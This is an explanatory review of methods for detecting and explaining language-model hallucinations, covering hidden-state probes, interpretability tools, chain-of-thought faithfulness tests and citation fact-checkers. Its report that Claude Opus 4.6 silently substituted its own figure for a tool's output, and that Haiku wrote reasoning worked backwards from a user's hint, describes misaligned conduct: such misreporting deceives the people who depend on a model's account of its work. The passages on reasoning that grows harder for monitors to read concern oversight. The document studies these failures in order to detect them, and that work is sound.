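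A simpler explanation could account for part of this. If hiding the question made the probe classify every answer as hallucinated, answers it had classified as correct would change label and count as question-anchored, while those it had already classified as hallucinated would keep their label and count as answer-anchored. Answers classified as correct are more accurate and cover better-known subjects, so the link to knowledge would follow without two separate mechanisms. The gains in detection suggest that this explanation does not fully account for the distinction, since averaging two ordinary probes improved the TriviaQA score only to 0.787.

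### New data

A probe meets distribution shift when the data in use differ from the data it learned from. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, which looks like some general sense of truth. However, the team reported

$$\max(\text{AUROC},\ 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, and this quantity can never fall below 0.5. Their stronger test subtracted the score of the best method based on token scores. After that, probes rarely had any advantage on a new dataset. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

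Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which is that each task may have its own direction for correctness. In two of their models, the directions for science questions, general knowledge and TruthfulQA were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. But the science direction beat log-probability by 6 to 20 percentage points on related general-knowledge subjects. Nearly perpendicular directions can evidently share useful information, so the angle alone does not explain when a probe will transfer.

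Artificial training examples cause a similar problem. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results but objected that many of the false statements in that dataset were absurd. One was about zebras that fly to get around, which a model would hardly ever write. On 245 sentences that the OPT model had generated, the reproduced probe had an AUROC of 0.72 at layer 20, the best layer for the artificial statements, and 0.77 at the last layer. Choosing the layer on artificial examples would therefore have led to a lower AUROC on the model's own sentences.

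Papers on new probes often change the features, the training data and the test at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varies these separately. It compares 19 sets of features on seven question sets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using the same linear probe throughout.

When the training and test questions came from the same set, raw hidden states and attention features were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit. Scores fell on a different question set, especially when the format also changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. The lead of raw hidden states narrowed considerably, and compressed features, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how widely the hidden states spread, kept more of their performance.

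The likely reason is that a raw hidden state also encodes the question's topic and format, which a probe with thousands of weights can use as shortcuts. A probe that sees only a few summary numbers has less opportunity to do this. This would also explain why replacing the linear probe with a more flexible neural network generally made transfer worse.

Srey and colleagues then tested a larger shift, applying probes trained on short benchmark questions to claims in long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Without labels from the new texts, probes on compressed features did about as well as methods that sample five answers. With Qwen3-8B they were among the best detectors, but with Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training often did as well or better. For some combinations of feature and subject, the probes performed close to chance. A laboratory that can label a few hundred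 of its own examples should therefore do so and use the raw hidden states.

### The failure on RAGTruth

RAGTruth seemed to be the hardest test for probes. It contains about 18,000 responses based on supplied passages or records, in which people marked every unsupported part. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on RAGTruth and five other datasets in *PARALLAX*. With Llama-3.3-70B, Azaria and Mitchell's probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, but only 0.46 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, which reads how hidden states change between four upper layers, scored 0.91 on HaluBench and 0.47 on RAGTruth. They conclude that RAGTruth is an unsolved benchmark for methods that read internal states.

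The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study used 500 RAGTruth responses and tested on 100 of them, about 31 of one class and 69 of the other. With so few, chance alone can move an AUROC by roughly 0.12 in either direction. DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each response but had only the other 400 responses to train on. The paper also says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. HaluBench may also be easier than it seems, since a baseline with no access to hidden states scored 0.77 on it.

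Small samples do not fully explain the results, because the study used just as few examples from HaluBench. But other researchers got Azaria and Mitchell's probe to work on RAGTruth and published an AUROC of 0.80 on responses by Llama models.

### Reading a different model's hidden states

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got much better results on RAGTruth with a model that had written none of the responses. This observer model reads the source, the question and the finished response in one pass. Software averages its middle-layer hidden states over the tokens of the response, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. The team trained the probe on 15,090 responses and tested it on another 2,700:

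| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer whether anything is unsupported | 0.42–0.73 |
| LettuceDetect-large, which reads only text | 0.864 |
| Probe on the observer's hidden states | 0.879–0.894 |
| Best probe averaged with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 |

The ranges cover four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Reducing the hidden states to 512 numbers helped because a probe on the full hidden states nearly memorised its training data under the default settings. With the largest observer, that probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training responses and 0.80 on new ones. A stronger L2 penalty worked slightly better than the reduction.

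Probing the observer's hidden states worked much better than asking it directly, but most of that gap probably comes from training on labels. The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled examples, while the question used none. LettuceDetect, which has about 400 million parameters and reads no observer's hidden states, was trained on the same labels and came within 0.03 of the best probe. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that models encode more than their answers show. The team also tried only one wording of the question, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

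Training probes on labels that matched the test data helped more than training them on a large number of labels that didn't. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on up to 428,619 trivia-style answers without source passages, and these probes reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They differed in other ways too, but in a fairer comparison, probes trained on matching labels still scored 0.08 to 0.21 higher.

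The best probe's AUROC of 0.894 is partly due to pooling responses from strong and weak models. Six models wrote the responses, and a detector can score higher by ranking all of an error-prone model's responses as more suspect than a reliable model's. When the AUROC was calculated for each model separately, the average was 0.857. For GPT-4, which wrote something unsupported in 9.3% of its responses, it was 0.811. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was only about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Summaries were the hardest kind of response, and on summaries from another dataset the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.70. A scientist who has a strong model summarise papers should expect results closer to these lower figures.

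The researchers knew of no earlier work that probed a separate model as an outside observer, but Obeso and colleagues had tested the approach in 2025. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also describes LLM-Check, a 2024 detector that uses an auxiliary model's hidden states.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, extended hallucination detection to finding the first token of a hallucinated passage. They report that an outside model, even a smaller one, could match or beat a detector that reads the writing model's own hidden states. But in their test of SmolLM2 on its own text, the most precise detector had a precision of only 54% and a recall of 23% on these first tokens.

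### What observers imply about self-knowledge

If a model had private access to the truth of its own answers, its hidden states should reveal errors that another model's do not. RAGTruth provides little evidence about this because the source and the response are both in the text, so any capable reader can compare them. The models in *PARALLAX* were also reading text they had not written, because RAGTruth's labels belong to responses that other models wrote in 2023. Their failure on RAGTruth is therefore not evidence about self-knowledge.

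Errors about the world are a better test of whether probes rely on a model's private self-knowledge, because what a model can recall depends on its own training. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on another model's text as on text from the model being probed, so private self-knowledge seems to contribute little to what a probe detects, at least in the open-weight models they tested.

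One simple explanation is that the models share training text. Two models trained on much the same web pages will be familiar with the same people, drugs and genes, so one model can be used to estimate which subjects the other is likely to get right. They will also have learned many of the same mistakes. If both learned a misprinted melting point for gallium, 39.8 °C, the observer's hidden states for that number will probably resemble those for an ordinary recalled fact, whichever model wrote it.

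## Explaining why a model produced an output

A detector's score can make a researcher suspicious of a sentence, but it doesn't show what went wrong or what to check. An explanation of why the model wrote the sentence might show both. If a model produced a reference because the author's name was familiar, the researcher should look the reference up. If a summary came from the model's memory instead of the supplied article, they should go back to the article. Researchers look for such explanations in a model's internal mechanisms, in the reasoning it writes out and in its training data.

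### Familiar names

Probes seem to work partly by picking up whether a subject is obscure. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the parts of a hidden state that carry this information. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state $h$ as a combination of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

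For any token, most activations $a_j$ are zero. Researchers call a direction together with its activation a feature, and they infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

The team asked Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than the other. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Some features in the middle layers separated the groups well for all four kinds of name. One feature that marks unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling, and on "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist.

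To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden states at the name and at the end of the question:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d$$

With the unknown-name direction added, the smaller Gemma chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

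The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the direction may have less effect in normal use than in these experiments. In a better test, removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. That result is hard to explain unless the model normally uses the direction when it refuses.

A team at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which features raised or lowered the probability of the next token. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress this group. Haiku therefore apologises when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar, but answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan.

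The team tested this account by changing these features. When they activated the familiar-name features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, once chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, some of its answers became uncertain. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most effects appeared only at activations far above normal, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

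In one of their examples, Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

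Familiarity with a name can therefore stop a model from refusing to answer even when it has not learned the particular fact. Cheang and colleagues' probes had trouble detecting the same kind of error. A scientist using a commercial chatbot can't see the features, but can check references to well-known authors as carefully as references to obscure ones. A laboratory that runs Gemma 2 can inspect the features because the autoencoders and the team's code are public.

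### Right answers that the model does not choose

Not every wrong answer means that the model failed to learn the fact. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions where the right answer was detectable inside the model but a different one came out. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and looked only at the first token of the answer. If $z_a$ is the raw score of the right token at the final layer and $z_b$ is the score of its strongest rival, the model chooses correctly when the margin is positive:

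$$M = z_a - z_b$$

For the middle layers, they tested whether the right token outscored up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities when the question was about a birthplace. They measured this in three ways, because different tools can give different results for what a hidden state contains. In a substantial share of the failures, the right token came out ahead on all three measures in the middle layers, even though another token scored highest at the end.

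Ruscio and Thompson then raised the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this put the right token first in the majority of failures. That is partly arithmetic, since a large enough increase in any token's score will put it first, and they say that the edit does not identify the original cause of an error. More importantly, most of the full answers were still wrong, so finding the right first token inside a model does not show that the model could have given the right answer.

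The edit also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used to check a draft. In the same work, the model got some facts right with one prompt format and wrong with another. Copying internal activity from the successful run into the failing one increased support for the right answer. This is another reason to rephrase a question, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, and to consult an outside source if the answers disagree.

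### The supplied document or the model's memory

A model summarising an article can make errors because it relies on what it learned in training. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which appears to store much of the knowledge from training. *ReDeEP* (2024) measures the two parts separately. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025), which extends the method, gives the formulas.

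The external context score measures how closely a new token relates to the supplied text. The software finds the tokens in the document that receive the most attention, averages their hidden states to get $e$, and compares this average with the new token's hidden state $x$:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

The parametric knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward part changes the prediction. The software converts the hidden states before and after that part into probabilities over the vocabulary, $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$, and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

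$$P = \text{JS}(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{after}})$$

A weighted sum over selected layers and attention heads, which are separate units within the attention part, gives the hallucination score for the token:

$$R = \sum_{l} \alpha P_l - \sum_{l,h} \beta E_{l,h}$$

For example, one summary says the Food and Drug Administration rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says it approved one. If the hidden state for "rejected" bears little relation to the relevant passage and the feed-forward parts push strongly towards that word, $R$ is high. A researcher would then have reason to suspect that the word came from the model's training.

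*ReDeEP* reports better detection than earlier methods on RAGTruth and one other dataset. Scoring longer chunks of text generally worked better than scoring single tokens. Wang replaces both scores with a probe's estimates of semantic entropy and reports a further improvement of 3% to 10%. His version is harder to interpret because it is unclear what semantic entropy means for one word in a supplied document.

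The scores are better at detecting ungrounded statements than false ones, since a correct fact from memory can produce the same high $P$ and low $E$ as an error. Calculating them requires white-box access, so they suit a laboratory that runs its own summarising system and wants to know whether an error came from the model's memory or the articles it retrieved.

### Turning internal activity into text

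Researchers have to work out what each sparse autoencoder feature means, and probes give only a number. Newer tools describe a model's activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using examples that pair activations with questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train a model to write these descriptions mostly without such labeled examples.

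Their method uses two copies of the model. One receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the team measures as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

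Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A value of 0 means doing no better than always guessing this average, and 1 is perfect. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In a case study directly relevant to research work, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then used its own figure. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this explanation.

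The number happened to be right. In a data analysis, a model behaving the same way would present its own estimate as the output of a script. A scientist can catch this without access to hidden states by saving the script's output and comparing it with every number in the model's report.

The descriptions themselves contain hallucinations. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the text and found that broad themes were right more often than specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by another method. Checking against the text works only for claims about the input, because nobody can look up what the model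 was representing.

A narrower tool has a more testable job. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, trained an adapter called the Latent Critic to check tool calls, in which a model sends a structured request to another program. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date and the model fills one in, the adapter should output "ungrounded: date". For a scientist, the equivalent might be a literature search with a date range that nobody specified. These are the AUROCs for detecting such invented values, on tasks like those in training and on new ones:

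| Detector | Qwen3-4B, similar | Qwen3-4B, new | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Trained judge, reads text only | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

The adapter named the invented field correctly more than 80% of the time on tasks like those in training. At a threshold that flagged 1% of acceptable calls, it caught 38.7% of Qwen's invented values. In 1,000 calls, 100 of them with invented values, it would correctly flag about 39 and falsely flag about 9. With the Llama model, however, it performed worse on new tasks, close to the level of the text-only judge, and neither was very useful. The comparison with the linear probe is also uneven, because the probe's test left out calls to the wrong tool.

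Anthropic has been moving its research towards such tools. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

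Outsiders can already use some of these tools. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a public interface for several open-weight models, and the code is also available. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved "lens" for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, with a demonstration on a Qwen model, though they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. A scientist could use either tool to guess why an open model made an odd claim, but neither gives sufficient grounds to accept or reject the claim.

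### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause of an answer

Anyone can read the reasoning a model writes out, often called its chain of thought, but the model may have reached its answer in another way. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a clear failure, in which a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, as if this were an ordinary step in the calculation. Internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the written steps changed to reach the new one. When Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, a suggestion did not change its final answer.

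Most tests of faithfulness need only the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common one. Researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, preceded by a hint that favors a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the test counts the reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint. A model that switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of them would have a faithfulness score of 25%.

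The paper objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A summary of reasons always leaves something out, but it may still describe steps that mattered. Conversely, a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Some switches to B may also be due to chance, and asking the question several times without the hint would show how often the model chooses B anyway.

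Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked how the answer changed, if at all. If the answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake in an early step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. But a model may also recover from the mistake or solve an easy problem another way, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original reasoning was made up.

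Results vary with the model, the task and the form of the reasoning. One comparison in the review found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one multiple-choice test and only hints that appeal to a user's opinion. The review also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. Reasoning that contains no false statements can still omit the factor that decided the model's answer.

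Models' reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The encouraging results for older reasoning models may therefore not hold for current ones.

A scientist can run a version of the hint test on any chatbot. For example, to find out whether a set of trial results supports a drug's effect on blood pressure, they can ask neutrally in several new conversations, then ask in several more after saying that they expect a positive effect. If the chatbot's conclusion shifts toward the stated expectation, its supporting argument deserves little weight, even if it sounds sensible.

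Checking the reasoning line by line can still expose errors even if the reasoning is unfaithful. An invalid step makes a derivation unreliable, even if the model reached the result in some other way. Such checks seem to complement probes on internal states. Researchers reported in October 2025 that these probes were good at finding factual errors but poor at finding logical ones, while checks of written reasoning showed the opposite pattern. For a question such as "Who discovered this protein?", the reasoning often consists of further claims from memory, with nothing to check them against. In mathematics, the steps are written out, but a model can be confidently wrong about them.

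The contrast is less sharp than that finding suggests, because probes can evidently detect some errors in reasoning, at least on benchmark problems. Orgad and colleagues' probe and Obeso and colleagues' entity probes both did well on mathematics. It still makes sense to check a derivation by recalculating it and a fact by looking it up.

### Tracing an output to training documents

The training text that taught a model to give an answer could also help explain that answer. The simplest method is to search the training data for passages that match the output. This requires access to the data, which most commercial developers keep private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has released the training data for its OLMo models, along with a tool called OLMoTrace that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answers and that data.

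A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they are true or that the model's answer depended on that document. If a search found the misprinted melting point for gallium on hundreds of web pages, those pages would probably explain the error, but a careless reader could mistake them for evidence that the figure is correct. Short matches are even less informative, because an invented reference may combine a real author, a real journal and a common phrase from real titles. Each part would then have a match, even though the full reference appears nowhere in the data.

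Finding no match in the training data is also weak evidence of hallucination, because a model can restate a fact in words that no training document used, or correctly combine information from two documents.

A more direct measure asks how the output would change if a document had been missing from training. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the trained model and $\theta_{-d}$ the parameters it would have had without document $d$. The document's influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

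$$I(d) = \log p(y \mid x; \theta) - \log p(y \mid x; \theta_{-d})$$

A positive value means that the document made the answer more likely. Retraining a large model once for every document would take far too much computation, so practical methods estimate the difference. Even an exact value could mislead when many documents repeat the same claim. If hundreds of pages repeat the gallium misprint, removing any one of them barely changes the probability of the answer, so each page's influence is near zero even though together they caused the error.

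Developers can guess the cause of an output and then search the training data for examples that fit. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's internal activity and saw that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the question gave any plausible sign of this. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of the cause.

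Scientists who use commercial models cannot search the training data, but they can search the web for an exact phrase from the output. A match may lead to the original publication, which they can read and assess, although it does not show that the page was in the training set. If a long passage matches exactly, the wording may be someone else's and should not go into a paper without quotation marks and a citation.

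## Checking claims against evidence

Fact-checking programs compare a text with outside sources. Most split the text into claims, retrieve evidence for each claim, check whether the evidence supports it, and combine the results.

### From FActScore to faster checkers

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. The software looks for support in Wikipedia and reports

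$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported facts}}{\text{number of facts}}$$

One method scores a text by the percentage of its facts that are supported, so a biography with 40 supported facts out of 50 scores 80%. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out that the method relies on a single Wikipedia page, which will rarely cover a specialised research question.

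SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model rewrites each atomic fact so that it makes sense alone, checks whether it is relevant, writes search queries, and judges the fact from the results. Including the search, this takes five steps per fact, and a long answer can contain hundreds of facts.

Later programs reduce this work. VeriScore checks only claims that a source could confirm, skipping opinions and suggestions. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident in its verdict. This saves time, but a confident error could go unchecked. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes MiniCheck, which uses a small model to judge sentences without splitting them.

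Checking whether a source supports a claim is quick once the source is available. Rathmayr and colleagues found that LettuceDetect-large took 81 milliseconds per response on RAGTruth. MiniCheck took 131 milliseconds on an older graphics card. Its AUROC was much lower, at 0.663, but LettuceDetect had the advantage of being trained on RAGTruth's labels.

### Checking research reports

Scientific claims often depend on details spread across a whole paper, which a search snippet won't show. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built DeepFact-Eval to check the output of deep-research agents, programs that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for a claim's context and searches for relevant documents. It summarises each document, then uses follow-up questions to look for details the summary may have left out. If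 the evidence is still insufficient, it keeps searching until it reaches its budget.

The team tested several checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports, in fields such as public health and environmental engineering:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 78% | $0.18 |
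| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 24% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 20% | not reported |

All but the last used GPT-4.1. The fourth column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported. Approving every claim would therefore have scored 61%, better than SAFE.

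Checking claims in groups lets through nearly twice as many unsupported claims as checking them one at a time (fourth column). Huang and colleagues describe the loss from grouping as minor, but it looks larger by this measure. For a report with 300 claims, checking costs about $350 one claim at a time and $63 in groups.

The test may favour DeepFact-Eval because experts revised the benchmark's labels after reading arguments from several agents, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. Revision did make the experts more accurate. On a hidden set of claims with known answers, they judged 60.8% correctly when working alone and 90.9% after three rounds of revision. DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels on two datasets from other teams, so its accuracy does not depend entirely on its own benchmark.

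### Where the steps fail

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims to check can separate a result from its conditions. Suppose an article reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg in adults under 60 but had no effect in older adults in a trial, and a draft reports the 5 mmHg reduction for adults over 60. A program might split the draft's sentence into "The drug lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg" and "The trial included adults over 60". The article seems to support both claims, even though the draft's sentence is false.

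*VeriFact* (2025) notes that FActScore is especially prone to losing context because it splits each sentence into facts without using the other sentences. For example, one resulting fact, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", doesn't identify the film. Programs such as DnDScore add the missing context back to each claim. Huang and colleagues instead judge each sentence whole and reject it if any part lacks support.

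The search can also miss the right paper. When SAFE finds nothing, it tends to label the claim unsupported, which helps explain why it labeled only 41% of the supported claims correctly. Paywalls make this worse. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) found that 37% of the real papers that research agents cited were not publicly accessible. Even with the right file, a checker can get the wrong numbers. Two of the older articles in the study existed only as scanned images, and text recognition corrupted the exponents.

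Judge models sometimes accept a paper on the right topic as support, and some evaluation prompts require this. When only a reference's title is available, *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, has its judge count the reference as support if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. A claim that a drug works would then be counted as supported by a trial with a relevant title, even if the drug failed in that trial. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation as relevant if the snippet supports some of the statement's key points. *CompareDR* (2026) has stricter fact checks, in which the judge must preserve qualifiers and experimental conditions, mark incomplete support as "partial" and refuse search snippets as proof. The judge must also treat a failure to obtain a document as missing evidence, not as an error in the claim.

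Combining the verdicts into one percentage hides how much each claim matters. A draft with 49 supported claims out of 50 scores 98%, even if the unsupported claim is its main result. A list of the unsupported claims is therefore more useful to an author than the percentage.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

A citation can lead to a real, relevant paper that does not support the claim it is cited for. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. Looking up a title shows only whether the source exists.

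People also misstate what their sources say. A 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge, cited in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), estimated that about 25% of the statements that medical articles attribute to a reference contain an error, and about 12% contain a major one.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can detect such errors. They assembled 1,453 citations and paired each with a passage from the cited paper. About a third of the citations were correct, and each of the rest had one of nine kinds of error. People had deliberately introduced most of these errors. The researchers gave eight models each citing sentence with its passage and asked what kind of error, if any, the sentence contained.

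Liu and colleagues report that the models separated correct citations from incorrect ones very well, with an average F1 score over the two labels of 0.92 to 0.97 when the models reasoned first. But they also report an F1 of only 0.78 to 0.86 for the "correct" label. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the average of the two scores can be at most 0.93, so at least some of these figures must be wrong. The test was also easier than real use, because the models already had the relevant passage and 45% of the wrong citations came with a passage that contained no support.

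Models had much more trouble finding subtle errors. F1 was between 0.28 and 0.53 for over-generalisation, where a sentence extends a specific finding too far. Models also missed some wrong names because they silently corrected them before judging the sentence.

If a citation has the wrong identifier, a checker that follows it can compare the claim with the wrong paper. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study of 8,050 references from three models with web search. Between 11.5% and 29.6% of the references had problems, depending on the model, and most of these had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

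### From association to cause

Suppose a study followed 12,000 adults for ten years and found that those who drank at least three cups of coffee a day were 15% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes. A draft cites this invented study for the sentence "Drinking three cups of coffee a day reduces the risk of type 2 diabetes by 15%." A checker could reach two quite different sets of verdicts:

| Claim in the sentence | Judge that matches topic and numbers | Judge that reads the study design |
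|---|---|---|
| The study concerned coffee and type 2 diabetes | supported | supported |
| The amount was three cups a day | supported | partial, because the study says at least three |
| The difference in risk was 15% | supported | supported |
| Coffee caused the difference | supported, or missing from the list | not supported |

The topic, the number and the direction of the effect all match. The serious error is the word "reduces". The researchers did not assign anyone to drink coffee, and those who drank more may also have exercised more or weighed less. To detect the error, the checker has to keep the causal claim when it splits the sentence, identify the study's design, and apply the rule that an observational study of this kind cannot establish cause by itself. An accurate sentence would say that adults who drank at least three cups a day had a 15% lower risk.

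A checker that searches the whole web might approve the original sentence because other pages also claim that coffee prevents diabetes. If a randomised trial had shown this, the sentence could be true, but the cited study would still be the wrong citation. A scientific paper needs separate checks for whether a claim is true and whether its citation supports it.

Language models often make this kind of overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee tested about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to over-generalise (cited in Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*).

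### How often current systems overstate their sources

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger measurements of whether cited sources support a model's statements. It covers 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models, and doctors helped to validate it. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

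Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models as deep-research agents. They had a language model judge whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
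| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A reader who only clicks the links would think nearly all these citations were sound. The figures in the last column are probably too low, though, because of the test's rules. The test scores each citation separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two papers can be marked unsupported by both. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

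Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracies from DeepResearch Bench of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions and standards of support, so a score on one is a poor guide to how a system would do on another.

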